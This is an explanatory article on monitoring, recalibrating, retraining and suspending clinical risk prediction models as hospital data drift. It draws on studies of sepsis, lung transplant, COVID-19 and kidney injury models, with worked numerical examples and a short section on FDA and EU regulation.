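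| | Loss passes the limit | Alarm, verified outcomes only | Alarm, both kinds of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 760 |
| Question answering | Step 280 | Step 530 | Step 500 |

A third monitor, which used no verified outcomes, never raised an alarm in the image test, although the loss had passed the limit. Adding machine-estimated outcomes to the verified ones shortened the delay by 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. For a hospital that verifies one chart a day, a 20% shorter delay would mean an alarm after about five months instead of six and a half.

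The monitor also averages the loss over the whole time since deployment, so a long period of good performance delays the alarm. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for a year and then jumps to 20%, and the limit is set five percentage points above the original rate. The average will not pass the limit for another year. A hospital could restart the average regularly, but it would then have to divide the permitted false-alarm risk among the restarts.

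Choosing which charts to review can give a more precise estimate from the same number of verified outcomes. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) use several models to estimate outcomes and send doctors more of the cases those models are uncertain about. To avoid bias, they weight each verified case by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a case with a 10% chance counts ten times.

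The researchers tested this on three healthcare tasks, including estimating how common an underactive thyroid was in a set of patients. With tight budgets, confidence intervals were 10% to 40% narrower than with a single model. The researchers warn that drift could make their measures of uncertainty outdated. By their proof, this would not bias the estimate as long as every case had some chance of review, but it would widen the interval because doctors would be reviewing less informative charts.

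These methods help only when the event has already happened and can be looked up. A chart review can establish whether a patient had sepsis last week, but not whether she will die within the next six months. A hospital also cannot use the earliest outcomes as its verified sample, because one month after a set of six-month predictions, the only patients whose outcomes are certain are those who have died.

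## Recalibrating, retraining or withdrawing a model

When monitoring detects a problem, a hospital has to find the cause before choosing a repair. It might only need to fix a data feed or move the decision threshold, or it might have to refit the model or withdraw it. A larger repair can correct more kinds of error but needs more data, and a model refitted to too few patients can perform worse than the outdated one.

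### Ruling out a data fault

Davis and colleagues note that correcting a technical error can be enough to restore a model's performance. For example, if a laboratory switches from reporting creatinine in milligrams per deciliter to micromoles per liter, a normal result of 1 becomes 88, and a model built for the old unit will calculate risk as if the patient's kidneys were failing. An analyst can look for such errors by comparing each feature's units, codes and share of missing values before and after the change, and by recalculating a few patients' predictions from their charts.

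Updating the model without first checking its data feeds can cause a new error later. If a failed feed halves every patient's predicted odds, an analyst who hasn't noticed the failure might update the model to double them. Once someone repairs the feed, the model will still double the odds, so a patient with a true risk of 10% will get a prediction of 18%.

The hospital should also check whether it still uses the model on the same kinds of patients, and whether the model's alerts are leading to treatment that prevents the predicted events. If they are, recalibrating on the treated patients can lower predictions that were right.

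Sometimes the best response is to leave the model alone. At Vanderbilt, Davis and colleagues saw a possible fall in the O:E ratio of a readmission model during the last year of a four-year check. The model is meant to judge the quality of care, so the fall could mean that care had improved, in which case recalibrating would erase the evidence.

### Correcting the predicted risks

If the ranking is still good, an analyst can usually correct the predictions without changing the model itself:

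logit(p′) = a + b logit(p)

Here p is the model's prediction and p′ is the corrected one. The smallest correction keeps b at 1 and fits only the intercept, a. If better treatment has halved every patient's odds of the event, a is ln(0.5), or −0.69. A predicted risk of 10% means odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. Halving the odds gives 0.056, or a risk of 5.3%. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 33%.

This correction, like any other with b above 0, leaves AUROC unchanged because a + b logit(p) rises with p and so keeps patients in the same order.

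Fitting b as well corrects predictions that are too extreme or too close to the average. For the invented hospital whose features became less informative, the best fit is a = −0.52 and b = 0.33. Predictions of 10%, 30% and 50% become 22%, 31% and 37%, close to the true risks of 22.5%, 30% and 37.5%. But AUROC is still 0.59, and only better features could restore the ranking. The model also no longer triggers any alerts at the hospital's threshold of 40%.

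Correcting some errors requires a curve instead of a straight line. When a model overestimates middle risks but underestimates low and high ones, the errors can balance so that the best-fitting line has a = 0 and b = 1, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

An intercept correction fully corrects for a pure label shift, and the hospital can calculate it from the event rates alone. Between October and January, the share of patients with flu rises from 5% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by 4.75. Multiplying the odds of the flu model's two predictions by 4.75 raises the predictions from 30% to 67% and from about 1% to 5%, which match the January rates.

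Fitting *a* to individual patients' outcomes avoids an error that arises when the factor is calculated from average risks. When patients' risks vary, multiplying everyone's odds by some number raises the odds of the average risk by less than that number. In January, the model's average prediction is 8%, and dividing the odds of 20% by the odds of 8% gives a factor of only 2.9. With that factor, the corrected model would predict only 156 cases for every 200 that occur.

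If staff see only alerts and never the percentages, changing the alert threshold can work as well as recalibrating the model. If everyone's odds have halved, an original prediction of 18% corresponds to a corrected risk of 10%, so raising the threshold from 10% to 18% flags the same patients as recalibrating the model and keeping the threshold at 10%. This is useful for commercial models because, as Davis and colleagues point out, licenses may forbid a hospital to recalibrate or retrain them.

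The table lists the smallest repair for each kind of failure. Apart from the threshold, the repairs broadly follow the advice in *Learning from drops*, a 2026 review of AI in liquid biopsy (testing samples such as blood for signs of cancer).

| What has gone wrong | Smallest repair | Values to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are right, but alerts exceed what staff can handle | Move the threshold | None |
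| Everyone's odds are too high or too low by the same factor | Intercept | 1 |
| Risks are also too extreme or too close to the average | Intercept and slope | 2 |
| Some predictors matter more or less than before | Some or all of the model's weights | Up to one per weight, plus the intercept |
| The model lacks important information | New predictors or a new model | More still |

### Letting a test choose the repair

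It is often unclear from the data which row applies. Vergouwe and colleagues (2017) proposed a closed testing procedure that moves from the smallest change to the largest. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* gives these steps:

1. Refit the whole model to the new data and compare it with the original. If it does not fit significantly better, keep the original.
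2. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with an intercept correction. If the refitted model is not significantly better, correct only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, make the same comparison with an intercept-and-slope correction.
4. If the refitted model beats that too, use the refitted model.

In one of Vergouwe's examples, a prostate cancer model needed an intercept adjustment of 2.58, which changes the odds about thirteenfold. A direct test of a full revision against the original model was significant, because the original was so poorly calibrated that almost any update would have improved it. But the revised model was overfitted, with a calibration slope of 0.86, and the closed testing procedure selected the intercept correction instead.

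These tests compare how well regression models fit, so they do not carry over easily to a random forest. In 2019, Sharon Davis and colleagues at Vanderbilt published a procedure that works for both kinds of model. It weighs simplicity against accuracy and allows for the uncertainty of a small update sample. In simulations, its usual recommendations were:

| Simulated change | Usual recommendation |
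|---|---|
| None | No update |
| Patient mix | No update or a modest recalibration |
| Event rate | Intercept correction |
| Links between predictors and outcome | Refitting |

The updates the procedure recommended calibrated the model at least as well as more complex ones. On two models for US veterans' hospital admissions, however, small samples led the procedure to choose simpler updates than later performance would have justified, which is probably safer than choosing overly complex ones.

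In the veterans' surgery study, Davis and colleagues limited this procedure to recalibration at most, which may partly explain why the death and pneumonia models did not regain their accuracy. A correction fitted to all patients also helped some more than others. As the original models aged, the accuracy gap between men and women widened for all three outcomes. Updating returned the gap nearly to its initial size for readmission and slowed its growth for death, but had no effect on it for pneumonia.

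### Refitting on 60 deaths

Refitting a model on too little data can go badly, as a study of lung transplants shows. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) used data on 2,853 US transplants between 2007 and 2009 to build a model that predicted death within a year. They then updated it every quarter on patients from 2010 to 2015 and tested each version on the next quarter's patients. Mortality fell from 17.8% in the first period to 13.2% in the second.

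| Quarterly strategy | AUROC, one quarter of data | Slope, one quarter of data | AUROC, eight quarters of data | Slope, eight quarters of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.608 | 0.80 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.607 | 0.92 |
| Closed testing | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.600 | 0.64 |
| Refit | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

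Refitting meant estimating 15 values from about 60 deaths. The resulting slope of 0.02 means the differences between predictions were far too large. Closed testing did almost as badly, because five of its 12 updates on a single quarter's data were full refits. With so few deaths, the test apparently selected these refits because of chance patterns rather than real changes.

The Brier score was 0.118 without updates and 0.113 with either kind of recalibration. Predicting the average risk of 13.2% for every patient would have scored about 0.115, so the old model had become worse than this constant prediction, and recalibration made it only slightly better. No strategy could improve the model much because it had ranked patients so poorly from the start.

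Schnellinger and colleagues conclude that more frequent updates worked better for every strategy, but their figures support this only for recalibration. Refitting worked better when they did it less often, every two years on all the data since the last update, with a slope of 0.57 instead of 0.02. They also updated the model as if each quarter's outcomes were available by the next quarter. One-year mortality takes a year to observe, so a real transplant program would always have to use older data.

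### A level c-index in a changing epidemic

In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) tested model updates on simulated patients whose true risks they had set. They generated 600 datasets of 10,000 people in which the event rate fell from 5% to 2% a year over five quarters. For a survival model, the c-index is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient given the better prognosis lived longer.

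In the final quarter, the c-index averaged 0.81 with every strategy, including no updating. The calibration slope stayed within 0.02 of 1. Without updating, however, the calibration intercept moved further from 0 every quarter, while quarterly updates kept it close to 0. Correcting the intercept worked about as well as refitting. When the event rate stayed constant, updating made calibration slightly worse because each update added some chance variation.

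Recalibration was not enough when the simulation introduced a new treatment. Only a strategy that could add the treatment as a predictor improved the model's ranking of patients by risk, by 0.03 to 0.07 in one set of tests. In a harder version, with smaller datasets and a rare existing illness, only 5% to 32% of the datasets had enough events to refit the model, depending on the quarter.

Bayesian updating still worked in those cases. It starts from the previous model's weights and moves each one only as far as the new data justify, so a predictor with few new events barely changes. However, the method takes more computing, and one update on a million real records took 12 to 24 hours.

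Those records came from UK family doctors, and the researchers used them to predict who would catch and die of COVID-19 within 70 days. Recalibrating on the most recent data could make these predictions much worse. A model recalibrated on August to October 2020, when deaths were rare, had an intercept of 3.16 in the following winter quarter. That means roughly 24 deaths occurred for every one it predicted, yet its c-index was 0.94. The model without updates had an intercept of 0.56, or fewer than two deaths for each one predicted.

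The refitted and Bayesian versions had intercepts very close to 0 that winter. Both included regional case rates as a predictor, which recalibration cannot add, so their predictions could change as infections rose. In the last quarter, however, the original model had the intercept closest to 0. Tanner and colleagues found no single best method for these data.

### Recent data or enough data

A model trained on old data can be out of date on the day it goes into use. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, point out that when an event rate changes steadily, a model is calibrated to the middle of its training period. If the rate falls from 10% to 6% over five years, a model trained on all five years will predict about 8% on average, which is a third higher than the rate at the end of that period.

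Using only recent data makes the correction less precise. With one quarter of the lung transplant data, an intercept correction can be estimated only to within roughly 30% of the true odds. Eight quarters would narrow this to about 10%. If mortality were falling by 5% a year, the longer window would be about a year out of date on average and so wrong by about 5%, which the added precision would outweigh. In an epidemic that halves or doubles the death rate in a few months, the error from older data would outweigh the added precision.

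One compromise is to estimate the predictors' weights from many years of data and the overall level of risk from the latest year. Jenkins and colleagues describe this approach for diseases in which survival is improving. In the five-year example, the predictions would average 6.4%, much closer to the current 6%. The approach works because the weights, which take a lot of data to estimate, often change slowly. The overall level can change quickly, but correcting it requires estimating only one number.

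Another option is to reduce the weight of old data gradually. Tanner and colleagues gave past data 90% of its previous weight at each quarterly update. Data from a year earlier then counted for about two-thirds as much as new data, and all the past data together could never count for more than about ten quarters' worth. Their simulation results barely changed when they used figures between 50% and 99%, although results for a faster-moving disease might be more sensitive to the choice.

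*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (2026) reports the same trade-off across four successive national surveys. A more recent score could do worse than an older one, and a more flexible refit worse than a simpler one, when there were too few events to support the extra values. Small hospitals may never record enough events, and Davis and colleagues (2022) suggest that they might pool their data through existing health information exchanges.

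### On a schedule or after an alarm

A hospital can update a model at fixed intervals or only when monitoring detects a problem. In *Maintaining a National Acute Kidney Injury Risk Prediction Model*, Davis, Brown and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches for a model that predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterization. They used data from 90,295 procedures at US veterans' hospitals.

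| Strategy | Updates in six years | O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 0.75 |
| Yearly retraining | Five retrainings | 0.94 |
| Updates after alarms | One retraining, two recalibrations | 1.01 |

Yearly retraining still overestimated risk slightly, perhaps because each new version was trained on data from a time when injuries were more common. The choice between the two strategies mattered less than whether the model was updated at all. Most of the 18 regions had fewer injuries than the original model predicted. Under both updated versions, 16 regions were performing as expected and two were getting worse.

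*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a COVID-19 model that updates itself. The model estimates a hospitalized patient's chance of surviving 28 days. Each time the outcomes of another 500 patients were known, the software checked calibration in the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the average gap between predicted and observed rates was above three percentage points. The researchers tested this on 25,677 patients at 12 hospitals in the Northwell Health system in New York.

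| Update method | AUROC | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.758 | 0.119 |
| Intercept | 0.753 | 0.021 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.755 | 0.016 |
| Re-estimated weights | 0.749 | 0.014 |

Without updates, the gap between predicted and observed mortality was about 12 percentage points, almost exactly the fall in mortality from 23% among the earlier patients to 11% among the later ones. Correcting the intercept alone removed most of the gap. A boosted-tree model started with nearly as large a gap and improved just as much, so the more flexible method did not avoid the problem.

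The overall AUROC dropped slightly after recalibration, even though each correction preserves the order of the patients who receive it. The overall AUROC also compares patients from different months, and their relative order can change because their predictions went through different corrections.

Updating a model on a fixed schedule can also work. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026), weekly retraining gave an expected calibration error of 0.031, compared with 0.052 without retraining, and improved the intercept from 0.321 to 0.034. In a ten-year test of a cystic fibrosis survival model, Tanner and colleagues (2024) found that proactive and reactive updating both outperformed never updating. A schedule is easier to run, while alarms avoid unnecessary updates, so it might be sensible to check the model on a schedule and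 change it only when a check shows a need.

### Models that might need fewer updates

Building models that last would be better still. Training methods that look for patterns that hold across years have had little success so far, including in the study of sepsis and other events in Boston intensive-care records. A newer idea is to pretrain a large neural network on whole patient records before giving it a specific prediction task. The network learns to predict which codes will appear in a patient's record the next day, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. In principle, it should learn general patterns of illness that still hold when hospital routines change.

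Researchers pretrained two networks on the records of adults admitted to Stanford's hospital from 2009 to 2012. They used the networks' summaries of each patient as inputs to a logistic regression that predicted death in the hospital, a stay of at least a week, readmission and transfer to intensive care, and followed the results to 2021. For every outcome except readmission, this regression ranked patients by risk better than an ordinary regression on the same records, in both the early and the late years.

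The pretrained models started with a higher AUROC, but they clearly lost less of it over time only when predicting long stays. For death and readmission, their calibration deteriorated more than the ordinary regression's did. A hospital that installed one would rank patients better but would have to monitor the predicted risks at least as closely. These results come from one hospital and fairly small networks. Larger models may do better, but that remains to be shown.

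Jenkins and colleagues also mention a much simpler option, including the calendar date as a predictor. The model can then continue a trend, such as steadily falling mortality, without an update, but its predictions will become inaccurate when the trend stops.

Some models keep performing well without recalibration or retraining. The adolescent suicide study cites two earlier studies in which redeveloping a model brought little advantage because the existing one had remained stable.

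### What regulators require

Medical-device law can limit how quickly a manufacturer may update a model. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 2022 law, the FDA can instead give advance approval to a change control plan that describes the intended updates and how the manufacturer will test them. US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but they have no general duty to track calibration. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and review data on how their devices perform in use. The EU's AI Act is due to add monitoring duties for many AI-based devices, with room for updates planned in advance, but these duties had not taken effect for medical devices by late 2026. *Emerging technologies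 for early risk stratification and precision management* (2026) points to more detailed guidance on audit trails and change control in the FDA's Good Machine Learning Practice and a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST.

### Switching a model off

A hospital should suspend a model when acting on it does more harm than ignoring it and no quick repair is available. Hospitals can use net benefit to make this comparison. At hospital M in the German study, turning off the 2021 sepsis alerts would have been slightly better than leaving them on if staff had counted a missed case as only nine times as bad as a false alert. Raising the alert threshold might have been better than either.

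A hospital is more likely to suspend a model it does not own. Davis and colleagues (2022) note that drift has already forced hospitals to deactivate commercial tools, and that poor documentation of how a company trained its model can rule out a local repair even where the license allows one. They want owners to publish their maintenance plans and send updates to all customers. They also ask whether a hospital should pause a model that still works well overall but has become worse for one group of patients. There is no agreed answer, and pausing the model would take a useful warning away from everyone else.

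Staff who rely on a model need to know what to use while it is off and why they should trust it when it returns. They may also be the first to notice that it is failing, so the people who maintain it need to hear from them. A short notice may be enough for routine updates. The American College of Surgeons shows a banner on its surgical risk calculator that describes recent changes and asks users to report concerns. Davis and colleagues expect bringing back a suspended model to require more explanation than would fit in a banner.
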